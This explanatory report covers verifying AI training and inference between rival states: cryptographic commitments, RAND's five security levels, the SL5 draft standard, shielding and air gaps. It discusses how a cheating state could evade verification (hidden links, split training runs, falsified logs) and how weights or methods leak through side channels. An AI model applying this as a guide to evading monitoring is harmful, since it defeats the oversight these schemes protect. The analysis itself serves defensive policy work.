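# Data Center and Hardware Security for Verifying Sensitive AI Computations Between States

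## What states would be checking, and the two kinds of security it requires

Verification of AI computations means one state checking how another trains and uses its AI systems. It is still mostly theoretical. Interest in it comes from possible agreements to limit frontier AI, the most capable systems at any given time. A state that accepts such a limit will want to know whether its rival is complying, but the rival will not open its data centers if inspectors can steal its models. Data center and hardware security covers the part of this problem that involves the building, the chips, the monitoring devices and the people with access to them.

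### Models and the machines that run them

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training produces the weights by running the program on a huge body of text, images or other data in small batches. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the outputs improve slightly. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A large training run takes weeks or months, while inference continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without paying to train it.

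Both kinds of work run on AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic that models need. One chip is far too slow for a large model, so engineers connect dozens to hundreds of chips with very fast links to form a pod, which works as a single machine. A data center is a building full of pods, connected by a slower network and supplied with large amounts of power and cooling. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that the largest models of that time required tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars.

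Most verification plans start from the hardware because of that bulk. Inspectors can count AI chips, while copies of data and algorithms can cross a border unseen. Other kinds of processor do the same work much more slowly, except for the best consumer graphics cards, which Harack and colleagues say come close to AI chips in performance. A strict agreement would have to cover those cards too or limit what they can do.

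### A secret model, a compute limit and a secret test

The Prover is the state or company whose computations are examined and which wants to show that it complies. The Verifier is the state or international body that examines them. In a treaty between rivals, each state would be a Prover at home and a Verifier abroad.

The Verifier can do some of its work without the Prover's help. Satellites show new buildings and power lines, and spies may learn more. Harack and colleagues say this unilateral verification can make it hard for a state to leave a whole site out of its declarations, but they doubt that espionage could supply reliable, continuing knowledge of every computation in a rival's data centers. From the air, a hall that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that translates documents, so the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation to tell them apart.

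Suppose two states agree on two rules. Neither may use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a figure invented for illustration, to train any one model. Every large model must also pass a test showing that it will not help a user build a biological weapon. The Prover has trained a model for its military and wants to show that it obeys both rules, but will not reveal the model's weights, code, training data or purpose. The Verifier will not reveal the test questions.

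The compute limit looks like the easy half. The number of operations in a training run is roughly the number of chips, times the top speed of each chip, times the fraction of that speed which the chips reach in practice, times the duration. If the Prover used 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, at 40 percent of that speed, for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the total is

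10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵

or about a third of the limit. But the same hall, working all year, performs about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the limit. The Verifier therefore has to know what the chips did on the other 265 days, and in particular whether they went on training the same model. The Prover can document the run that it declares. Showing that it added nothing afterwards is much harder, because that is a claim about everything else the hall did.

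### Fixing a secret without revealing it

The Prover can start by making a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Commitments usually rely on a hash function, a public procedure that turns data of any length into a string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter changes the beginning to 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to work back from the string to the input, or to find two inputs that give the same string.

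A bare hash still does a poor job of hiding anything guessable, since a Verifier who suspects that the word is "hello" can hash it and compare. So the Prover draws a long random number r, joins it to the message m, and publishes

c = H(r, m)

where H is the hash function. Later the Prover reveals r and m, and anyone who kept c can repeat the calculation. Until then the Verifier learns nothing useful from c, a property that cryptographers call hiding. The Prover, for its part, cannot swap in a different m, and their word for that is binding.

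In the case above, m would be the weights, the code and the training data. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, while its commitment takes up 32 bytes. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes how the Prover could then bring the real data to a neutral data center, a very secure site that both sides oversee. Software there would compare the data with the earlier commitment, check the data against the agreed rules and release only the results. For the military model, there would be two results: under or over the limit, and pass or fail.

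Cryptography alone cannot prove that the chips worked on the data the Prover committed to. A commitment proves only that the data have not changed since it was made. The Prover could train a forbidden model and later commit to a harmless one of about the right size. To prevent that, equipment that the Verifier has reason to trust must produce the commitments while the computation runs, and the commitments must cover everything the hall computes. Meeting these requirements is mainly a problem of physical and hardware security, involving locks, seals, cables and chips.

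### Confidentiality and integrity

The equipment and the building have to meet two demands. The first is confidentiality, which means that the Verifier learns only the agreed verdict about the Prover's weights, code and data, and outsiders learn nothing. Confidentiality also protects the Verifier's secrets. Harack gives two reasons why parts of the test may have to stay secret. Questions that probe a model's knowledge of biological weapons may themselves contain dangerous information, and a Prover who knows the questions can "teach to the test", so that the model passes but is still dangerous.

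Integrity means that nobody has falsified the evidence or the machines that produce it. The Prover has the strongest motive to falsify them, and it owns the building. Its staff hold the keys, repair the racks and work there when no inspector is watching. Harack and colleagues plan for a covert adversary, a party that breaks the procedure wherever it expects not to get caught. The Verifier could also cheat, by faking a violation to accuse its rival, so the Prover also needs evidence that the Verifier cannot alter.

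A site can do well on one of these demands and fail the other completely. For example, the Prover's hall might have metal walls that block radio signals, no cables leaving the grounds, and guards who search everyone at the door, so that no foreign intelligence service gets the weights. Once a week, an officer brings out a sheet of paper with a new commitment and a statement that training has used 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The Verifier would have no good reason to believe it, because the Prover's staff control every machine that contributed to the sheet, and the walls that keep spies out would also hide a second training run.

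It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake. If the Verifier attached its own recorders to every cable in the data hall and sent a full copy of the traffic home, its analysts could reconstruct the training run batch by batch and no run could stay hidden, but they would also have the model.

Designers also cannot settle the two demands separately. If the Prover's engineers see the test questions, the Verifier has lost a secret, and any later pass is no longer evidence of anything. The Prover's secrets, in turn, depend on the equipment the Verifier brings in, because a recorder with one hidden transmitter could leak them. Each side therefore has to be able to examine the hardware on which the other relies. Harack and colleagues assume this for every machine in their schemes, with joint inspection at the start and continuous monitoring from then on.

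Ordinary security standards meet only half of this need. They are designed to help a data center's owner protect its assets from thieves, spies and disloyal employees. For example, the research organization RAND defined five Security Levels for AI developers, ranked by the strength of the attacker each can withstand. Two states with an AI agreement would want this protection, since neither gains if a third country steals a frontier model. But under such standards the owner controls entry, installs the software and keeps the logs, and when states verify integrity, the owner is the party being checked. An access log that the owner can edit may help identify an intruder, but it can't show that the owner complied with the agreement.

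A household electricity meter, for example, has to be secured against the customer whose house it sits in. The customer has years to tamper with it and a reason to do so, and the supplier therefore seals it. A modern meter that reports every few minutes also lets the supplier work out when the family is asleep.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

The same meter readings produce both effects, and states face a similar problem with much more at stake. The openness that would demonstrate a state's compliance can also make it less secure, or its leaders may believe that it does. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political obstacle to some AI agreements.

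Late in the Cold War, new methods of verifying missiles widened the range of deals that the superpowers could consider, and one result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he defended the treaty by arguing that its layers of procedures were good enough together.

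The tradeoff is harsher for computation than for missiles. An inspector can count missiles without learning how their guidance systems work, but the evidence needed to check a training run is the code, data and weights, which are themselves secret. Inspecting them would teach the Verifier too much, but without access it has to rely on the Prover's claims.

Harack and colleagues describe an ideal that would in principle remove the tradeoff, which they call verifiable confidential computing. A party's computations would stay perfectly private, and the party could still prove that all of them followed the rules. Harack and colleagues expect real systems only to approach this ideal. One reason to think such systems can approach it is that a human inspector remembers what he sees, whereas both sides can, as Harack points out, read an inspection program in full before it runs and confirm that it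 keeps and transmits only what the check requires.

The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have already demonstrated a small version of this. They inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organization, without showing one another the data. The demonstration is decent evidence that the procedure works, but weak evidence that the hardware is secure enough to use between states, because the participants were cooperating and the secrets were commercial. Harack thinks the underlying chip features, known as confidential computing, are probably good enough for ordinary commercial models, but that it might be foolhardy to trust them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

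States can also ease this tradeoff by negotiating how the checks are done. They can delay the checks, so that any information that leaks is already old. They can leave routine checks to software and call in people only when the result is ambiguous. They can keep AI halls away from advanced weapons and other sensitive equipment, so that inspecting the halls does not expose that equipment. Each of these measures has drawbacks. For example, a violation discovered after a year's delay may already have done its damage. The two states have to decide how much money, secrecy and time they will give up for a little more certainty.

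### What the Oxford report assumed and found

Harack and colleagues made four pessimistic assumptions so that their conclusions would hold even under unfavorable conditions. One was that developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. In the case above, the Prover could then break the limit by putting 6 × 10²⁵ operations into the model at each of two sites, with each site staying under the limit. Verification would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones, and the Verifier would need a way to tell whether jobs in different places belong to the same model.

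Another assumption was that algorithms would improve quickly, so that a given amount of computation would yield a more capable model every year. A ceiling of 10²⁶ operations that seems safe when the parties sign may therefore not seem safe for long. If they lower it, the rules will cover many more runs, including smaller ones.

The remaining two assumptions, both political, are that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for work that touches state secrets, and that future treaties might subject even this work to detailed rules. Together they rule out the convenient option of inspecting only civilian data centers. They are also why the report gives the tradeoff so much weight.

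Under these assumptions, the paper assesses how far states could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and after five years of serious effort.

| Example of an agreement | Verifiable in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, within political limits | Yes, within political limits |
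| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computational emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data center computations | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The political limit in the first two rows is that the sending state must find the risk of misuse tolerable. The row on data center computations covers both rules in the case above, and it is the only row where the answer changes from an unqualified no to an unqualified yes.

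The answer is "no" mostly because the necessary equipment and institutions are missing. The paper proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware in the data centers and a neutral data center for the sensitive checks. It estimates that devices outside the AI chip might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy. New mechanisms inside the chip would take years to spread, because manufacturers must first design and produce new chips and operators must then replace the old ones. Even for the outside devices, the paper acknowledges many open questions about difficulty, cost and time at scale.

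The "yes" deserves some caution because it rests on a literature review and informal exchanges among specialists in several fields, and nobody had built the full system at the time of writing. The five years begin only when important states commit money and people to the task. The pessimistic assumptions strengthen the technical finding, since a scheme that can handle scattered training and secret military uses should also handle easier conditions. But according to the paper, AI computations will remain largely unverifiable without political will.

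### Where diplomacy stands

In late 2026 the United States and China are talking about AI, but not yet about inspecting each other's data centers. On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in Manhattan that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. Within a week, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November, although the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

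Few details are available so far. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November talks, the Chinese state-media account 玉渊谭天 expected the two sides to work on a common definition of major risk and on rules for alerts, covering which incidents a state must report, how soon, with what information, and what follows if it fails to. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

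When President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day Bessent announced a more substantial result, an agreement between the leaders that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

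Almost none of these steps fall in the row of the Oxford table that five years of work could change. Exchanging test methods is knowledge sharing, which states can already do verifiably if they want to. The alert channel relies on each government to report its own accidents. The pledge on military decisions is the most important of the three. It is also the hardest to check, because it falls under the regulation of weapons, where Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after a long effort. By early December, there had been no reports of a separate November session of the AI dialogue. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump and Xi are due to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with their dispute over AI chips and export controls still unresolved.

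## Security levels and what each one withstands

If the talks between Washington and Beijing ever turn to inspecting data centers, each government will first want to know how well its own are protected against theft. The usual measure is a Security Level (SL) from one to five. RAND (2024) introduced this scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how AI developers could prevent the theft of their models, and standards writers and journalists have since adopted it.

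### Five levels and five attackers

RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and matched one level to each class.

| Level | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
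| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 experts, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Attackers at each level differ in access and skill as well as money. SL4 attackers can use state resources such as legal cover and communications interception. SL5 attackers also have infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades, and their skills are years ahead of anything public. The SL3 row combines crime syndicates with disloyal employees, who have few resources but a great deal of access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes about the same investment.

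The classes describe operations, so one country can appear in several rows. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year and save SL5-class operations for a handful of targets. A rival's best military model would plausibly be one of those targets.

RAND's wording also gets more cautious at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. Even at the lower levels, the claims cover only a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of a breach grows with the number of attempts. If a hall had a 95 percent chance of defeating any one SL4 operation, a figure invented for illustration, its chance of defeating ten independent operations would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A rival would have plenty of time to make ten attempts during a treaty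 that lasts for years.

### How a site moves up the scale

To work out what each level requires, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 routes to a model's weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-in, and the experts helped score how feasible each route was for each class of attacker. RAND then generally assigned the countermeasures for a route to the lowest level whose attackers could realistically use it. Eight of the routes are probably infeasible for attackers below the SL4 class, so a company that plans only for criminals may have no defense against those routes.

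Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 consists mostly of standard commercial products and good habits, such as multifactor login. At SL2, the weights stay on servers, never on laptops, and guards control who enters the data center. SL3 adds protection against insiders. Employees can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, several people must approve sensitive actions, and staff search the premises for unauthorized devices. At SL4, defenders stop trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points and build the most important restrictions into specialized hardware. SL5 adds a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, and mathematical proofs that key hardware components behave as designed. RAND also recommends independent layers of defense, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because a state may already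 know how to get through several of them.

One of the SL4 measures, a hardware limit on how fast data can leave, works because weights are so bulky. If the hardware lets out only 10 kilobytes per second, a thief who wants the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model needs

2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁴ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁸ seconds

or a little over six years. Rounding every weight to a quarter of its length would still leave the thief with more than a year and a half of copying. The experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some called it an incredibly useful tool that would barely disturb legitimate work, and others thought it both ineffective and harmful to that work.

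They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 operation. RAND compromised between such views and presents its lists of measures as starting points for security teams, not as a complete standard, so two states that wrote only "SL4" into a treaty could not expect their engineers to agree on what it requires.

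### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt to turn a level into specific requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the nonprofit project has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, chip suppliers, data center operators and national security officials. The project aims to make American AI companies able to switch on SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding they need it.

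The draft came out in March 2026 as version 0.1, and the Task Force updated it on 4 June. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay lists only what an organization must add to or change in an existing set of controls, so it is easier to adopt for those who already use that set. This one has 43 controls in 10 families, covering the building, the staff and the machines. Its threat model is the bottom row of RAND's table, a state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

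The Task Force limited the first version to measures with long lead times, such as construction, hardware purchases and workforce training. Operators can install a software patch in a day, but they can't easily rebuild a hall once it is full of chips. The Task Force argues that operators need to start on the slow measures now to keep SL5 within reach by 2028 or 2029. A hall that met all 43 controls would still fall short of SL5, since the Task Force expects that level to also require most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

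It is still unclear who should work in such a hall. The Task Force lists personnel vetting among its open questions, and an agreement between rivals would make that question harder. A background check by the Prover's government might show that an engineer is loyal to the Prover, but the Verifier would gain little from knowing that.

The list also includes what the Task Force calls adversarial detection. RAND found that most advanced intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them, so a long period without alarms is poor evidence that nobody has broken in.

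The third uncertainty is how much a company can do without its government. Some of the controls only approximate what government agencies can do, and the Task Force notes that the state may eventually have to take part. That would suit a company worried about foreign spies, but under a treaty, a government that helped secure the data hall would also be the party whose compliance is in doubt.

### Standards below the top level

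Most data centers follow older, general standards. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares the most widely used ones with the needs of a data hall that one company owns and uses to train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the settings they were designed for, which did not include AI training.

An ordinary data center concentrates its defenses on traffic that enters or leaves the building. In a training hall, however, an enormous volume of data moves between the chips over links that have no point where a security device could inspect it. An intruder who gets inside can exploit this. The lack of an inspection point also matters for verification, because the Verifier would want evidence from those links to establish what the chips were computing.

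The management network is another weak point. Servers contain small auxiliary computers that let operators restart and update them remotely, and an attacker who takes over this network may be able to spread through the whole cluster. Engineers also save copies of a partly trained model, called checkpoints, so that they can resume training after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model, but existing standards don't adequately cover access to checkpoints. Outside classified facilities, the standards also rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic emissions. As a stopgap, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and documenting where AI hardware requires something different.

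None of this corresponds directly to a Security Level. RAND's list for SL3 includes the measures in SP 800-171, one of the standards the Foundation examined, but they are one item among dozens, so a hall can pass a reputable audit and still be far from SL3.

NIST has started on requirements specific to AI. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the July 2026 draft of NIST SP 800-239, compares AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance. It divides a data center into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and describes the main threats and some possible solutions. The comment period closed on 25 September.

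The NIST draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort. RAND asks for guards and visitor records as early as SL2 and for a program against insider threats at SL3, so a data hall that followed only the NIST draft could not reach either level. The draft is groundwork for later guidelines, and where it falls on the scale will depend on what they require.

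RAND is working on a standard for SL3, the middle level of its scale. NIST's (2026) agenda for a workshop on 22 and 23 July lists a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on a "RAND SL3 Standard", in the same session as talks on the SL5 overlay and on NIST's own plans. SL3 is a sensible level to standardize, because RAND's experts disagreed more about its details than about the basic approach. A standard would also give auditors firmer requirements to check than the 2024 list does. It can be only a first stage for verification between states, because SL3 is meant to stop criminals and disloyal employees, while the other party to the treaty is a government.

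### Where data centers stand today

Public evidence about current security is thin, and most of it is expert opinion. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on interviews and other input from 21 specialists in cyber and hardware security. It concludes that the data centers now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It singles out side channels, which are unintended signals, such as power draw and radio emissions, that an attacker can use to infer secrets. Today's AI hardware probably has poor defenses against them, and independent researchers have trouble checking because manufacturers keep their designs secret. IAPS is also worried about tampering with chips, cables or cooling equipment before delivery, especially parts from China.

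In early December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of the two leading American AI companies. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) says that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarizes the same report and puts both below level 3. At either rating, neither company could reliably keep out a capable government.

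Anonymous sources are a weak basis for a precise number, and the reviews rate companies, whose data centers may be better or worse protected than their offices. But the general finding agrees with the IAPS findings and with the Institute for Security and Technology's view that current best practice falls short of SL5. Protecting the training hall well also helps less if copies of the weights exist elsewhere. RAND counted five environments in which developers must protect a model, including research, internal use and the public service, and a thief needs to breach only the least protected one.

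If the rating is roughly right, these companies are far from SL5. They can just about handle attackers with a budget of $1 million, while a treaty partner could send attackers with $1 billion. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

The obstacle is partly commercial, because AI companies have to keep their models online for millions of users. Without that constraint, much stronger protection already seems to be available. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes purpose-built sites that run finished models with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND judges that proven technologies are enough to build them now, although the restrictions would make them unsuitable for most customers. A verification site doesn't serve the public, so the restrictions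 would probably be much less of a problem there.

### An owner who cheats

RAND studied only the theft, copying and imitation of model weights, though it acknowledged that integrity also matters. As with ordinary security standards, the owner runs the defenses, even when every measure on the SL5 list is in place.

The insider RAND considers is an employee who betrays the organization, perhaps for money or out of resentment. In a treaty violation, the employees who falsify a log would be following the organization's instructions. Requiring several people to approve each sensitive action, for example, may not prevent this, because all of them work for the Prover.

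A cheating Prover also does not fit any of the five classes of attacker. It has the budget of the SL5 class but avoids most of that attacker's difficulties. For example, it does not need the armed break-in or military takeover on RAND's list of attack routes, because it can send everyone home for a weekend while a small team changes the equipment.

Some of the same measures would protect integrity if the Verifier shared control of them. If a change to the monitoring software requires two cryptographic keys and the Verifier holds one, the Prover can't make the change alone. RAND's SL3 list also includes frequent comparison of each system with a clean reference copy. That check would give the Verifier some assurance if the Verifier kept the reference copy and had reason to trust the machine making the comparison. Two halls with identical equipment and the same Security Level can therefore differ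 in whether they produce any credible evidence, depending on who holds the keys.

### A rival's equipment in the hall

Sharing control means letting in the Verifier's people and devices, which also conflicts with the SL measures because RAND treats outside equipment as a danger. Its SL4 measures ban devices near the machines that store the weights and prevent access by third parties. At SL5, hardware may come only from the organization itself or from an extremely reliable source, so a network tap supplied by a rival state violates that rule.

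Routine searches for unauthorized devices would not help against the adversary's device, because the Prover has authorized it. A foreign intelligence service normally has to corrupt a supplier or recruit an employee to get a device into such a hall, but here the Prover's own technicians would carry it in and connect it. A hall that could have resisted an SL5 operation before the device was installed might no longer be able to, and RAND's scale has no level for a site that has its main adversary's equipment installed by consent.

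A partial answer is to apply the SL4 and SL5 measures to the device itself. RAND calls for hardware audits at SL4 and formal proofs about key components at SL5, both of which are more realistic for a simple recorder than for an AI chip. The limit on output is also far more effective when a device has little to report. Suppose the tap sends one 32-byte commitment per second and has no other way to communicate. Even if the Verifier had secretly programmed it to send the weights instead, sending two terabytes would take almost 2,000 years.

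That calculation holds only if the device has no hidden transmitter, which the Prover would have to confirm by examining it. It also applies only to large secrets, because at the same 32 bytes per second, a 2,000-byte description of a new training method would leak in about a minute.

### Secrets small enough to remember

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight may be a training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code, or a trick that one researcher can explain to another in a few sentences. The most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to steal. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, rests on a compact idea that could have leaked in a casual conversation.

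These secrets are very valuable. Among language models from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of 2^(12/8), or roughly 2.8, each year. A state that stole a year's worth of methods could therefore get almost three times as much out of the same chips. Under a treaty that caps training at 10²⁶ operations, it could train a much stronger model without breaking the rule. Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, which can be used at once. Stolen methods are useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply them, but both the United States and China have all three.

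Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to obtain insights. Six of these have no direct counterpart in RAND's study of model weights. They include drawing information out of an employee in conversation, approaching former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered human intelligence gathering the most important threat. They also rated several methods, such as using exposed passwords and approaching former employees, as feasible even for amateurs.

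The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are defined against the same five classes of attacker. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are spread across laptops, documents and people's memories, so the main defense is to divide them into compartments and limit how many people know the whole. At ISL2 this is an informal habit of telling colleagues only what they need to know. ISL3 adds formal classification and lists of authorized people, and ISL4 separates the compartments with encryption. At ISL5 nobody works in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, all work on the insights takes place at approved sites, and researchers face travel restrictions and might live on the premises.

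The experts disagreed about whether the protection from the upper levels was worth the expense and disruption, though hardly any disputed that these levels would be expensive and disruptive. Several with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the need for soundproof rooms and shielding against emissions, but most of those from the intelligence community considered both essential against a state.

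A company may also reasonably choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. States negotiating over inspections would therefore need to know at least two security levels for each hall. Inspectors who carry no devices pose little direct risk to the weights, because nobody can memorize two terabytes. They could, however, remember a training method after a glance at a screen, and checking a training run may require reading the code that contains the method. This strengthens the case for having an inspection program read the code instead of a person.

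Compartmentalization also makes verification harder. The Verifier wants to follow a training run from the data to the finished weights, but an organization at ISL5 divides its work so that as few people as possible can see that much of it.

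## The building: walls, emissions and hidden channels

Dividing knowledge among employees limits what any one of them can reveal, but machines can also leak secrets through radio waves, sound and changes in power draw. The building has to contain these signals so that information leaves only by routes that both states have declared and can monitor.

### One wall, two fears

A side channel leaks information by accident, whereas a covert channel is a hidden path that somebody uses on purpose to send data past the monitoring. Both can use the same physical signal. For example, a server's power draw may reveal what kind of model is running, and a malicious program could vary it to send a message.

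The Prover mainly fears leaks to the Verifier, whose inspectors and devices will be inside the hall and whose intelligence service may be listening outside. The Verifier mainly fears undeclared links to other computers, because the Prover could use them to split a forbidden training run between two sites. The two halls would have to keep exchanging updates to the model, and a hidden cable or radio link would let them do so while each hall, taken alone, appeared to comply.

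The same boundary can address both fears. Harack and colleagues call it a digital perimeter, which data cannot cross without somebody noticing. The Prover knows what it installed and only has to look for what it missed, but the Verifier needs evidence that the building contains no other link, including one the Prover may have hidden. According to Harack and colleagues, the Prover would have to show that none of the hardware inside can send signals out by another route, and that nobody can bring in hardware that could. Both become harder to show as electronics shrink, because a smaller transmitter is easier to hide and a small drone could deliver it.

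### What the SL5 draft requires

The draft standard from the SL5 Task Force divides a site into Red Zones, where staff and machines may handle protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to it. Inside the Red Zones, the machines that read the model weights are in Weight Enclaves, small isolated networks that run only tested and signed code.

The walls follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for SCIFs, the rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the technical specifications for building them. The walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier that also muffles sound, and ducts, pipes and power lines must pass through it without leaving gaps. The SL5 draft forbids windows except where safety codes require them, and those must stay shut and block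 radio waves and light. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors that stops a stranger from following an employee inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, or within 15 if it is locked away.

An advantage of ICD 705 is that builders know it and anyone can read it, including engineers in Beijing. But it is demanding. The directive dates from 2010, and the Security Industry Association (SIA, 2026) reports that in January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all secret facilities of this kind in the United States to meet it by the end of 2028. Some of the government's own rooms have therefore presumably fallen short of it for years.

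TEMPEST is the US government's code name for the study and suppression of emissions that give data away. In 1985 Wim van Eck showed publicly that someone with an antenna outside a building could reconstruct the picture on a computer monitor from its stray radio waves. The SL5 draft requires wired connections for all equipment and radio shielding around Red Zones. It also requires power conditioning, which treats the electricity supply to prevent anyone from reading the computers' activity from the power line.

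For the details, the draft cites a TEMPEST standard from 1992. About half of the text was blacked out in the copy that Cryptome (1999), an online archive, transcribed after a freedom-of-information request. The request covered 22 TEMPEST documents, and the National Security Agency (NSA) released parts of only two. A Chinese Prover could hardly rely on an American standard to protect its secrets when it can read only half of it. Two states would do better to agree on how much weaker a signal must be outside the wall than inside, and then measure it together.

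Engineers measure that reduction in decibels (dB), with every 10 dB representing a factor of ten. NSA specification 94-106 requires as much as 100 dB at a frequency of 10 gigahertz, which leaves one ten-billionth of the signal's power. According to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, walls built to ICD 705 do not reach that figure. Reaching it requires shielding on all six sides, with special doors and filters. The SL5 draft reserves this heavier shielding for the racks in Weight Enclaves. The Task Force has not decided whether the racks need the full specification, or whether an enclave should have its own rack, room or building.

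Cables are also a weak point, so enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone has to run through a protected distribution system, which is hardened conduit with alarms. The usual rules for rooms that handle secret information require this only for unencrypted data, but the draft requires it for encrypted data too. Links between distant sites also need two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The Task Force is unsure whether even this would protect the traffic from a capable state.

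The draft also requires each enclave to stay within a single facility and forbids direct network links between enclaves. Large files can move between them only on encrypted drives. The Task Force concedes that this may make it infeasible to train a model across several sites. An AI company might well object to the rule, but though it is meant to prevent theft, it would be welcome to a Verifier worried about two halls sharing a training run.

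The whole network is air-gapped, so nothing connects it to the internet or any other outside network. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) reached a similar design from a different starting point, the losses that an AI data center must prevent. From there, they removed every process step and feature the data center could do without. Their design has fixed software, restricted deliveries, very few people on site and no networking. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited potential.

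An air gap is much easier to require than to verify. Harack and colleagues consider wired connections relatively easy to prevent and electromagnetic signals much harder, and they find it unclear how a Verifier could reliably check an air-gapped site. A complete air gap would also stop the Verifier from receiving evidence remotely, so the parties would need at least one narrow, declared outbound channel for commitments and alarms. Cameras would also need an exception, because the SL5 draft bans cameras, microphones and wireless devices from Red Zones.

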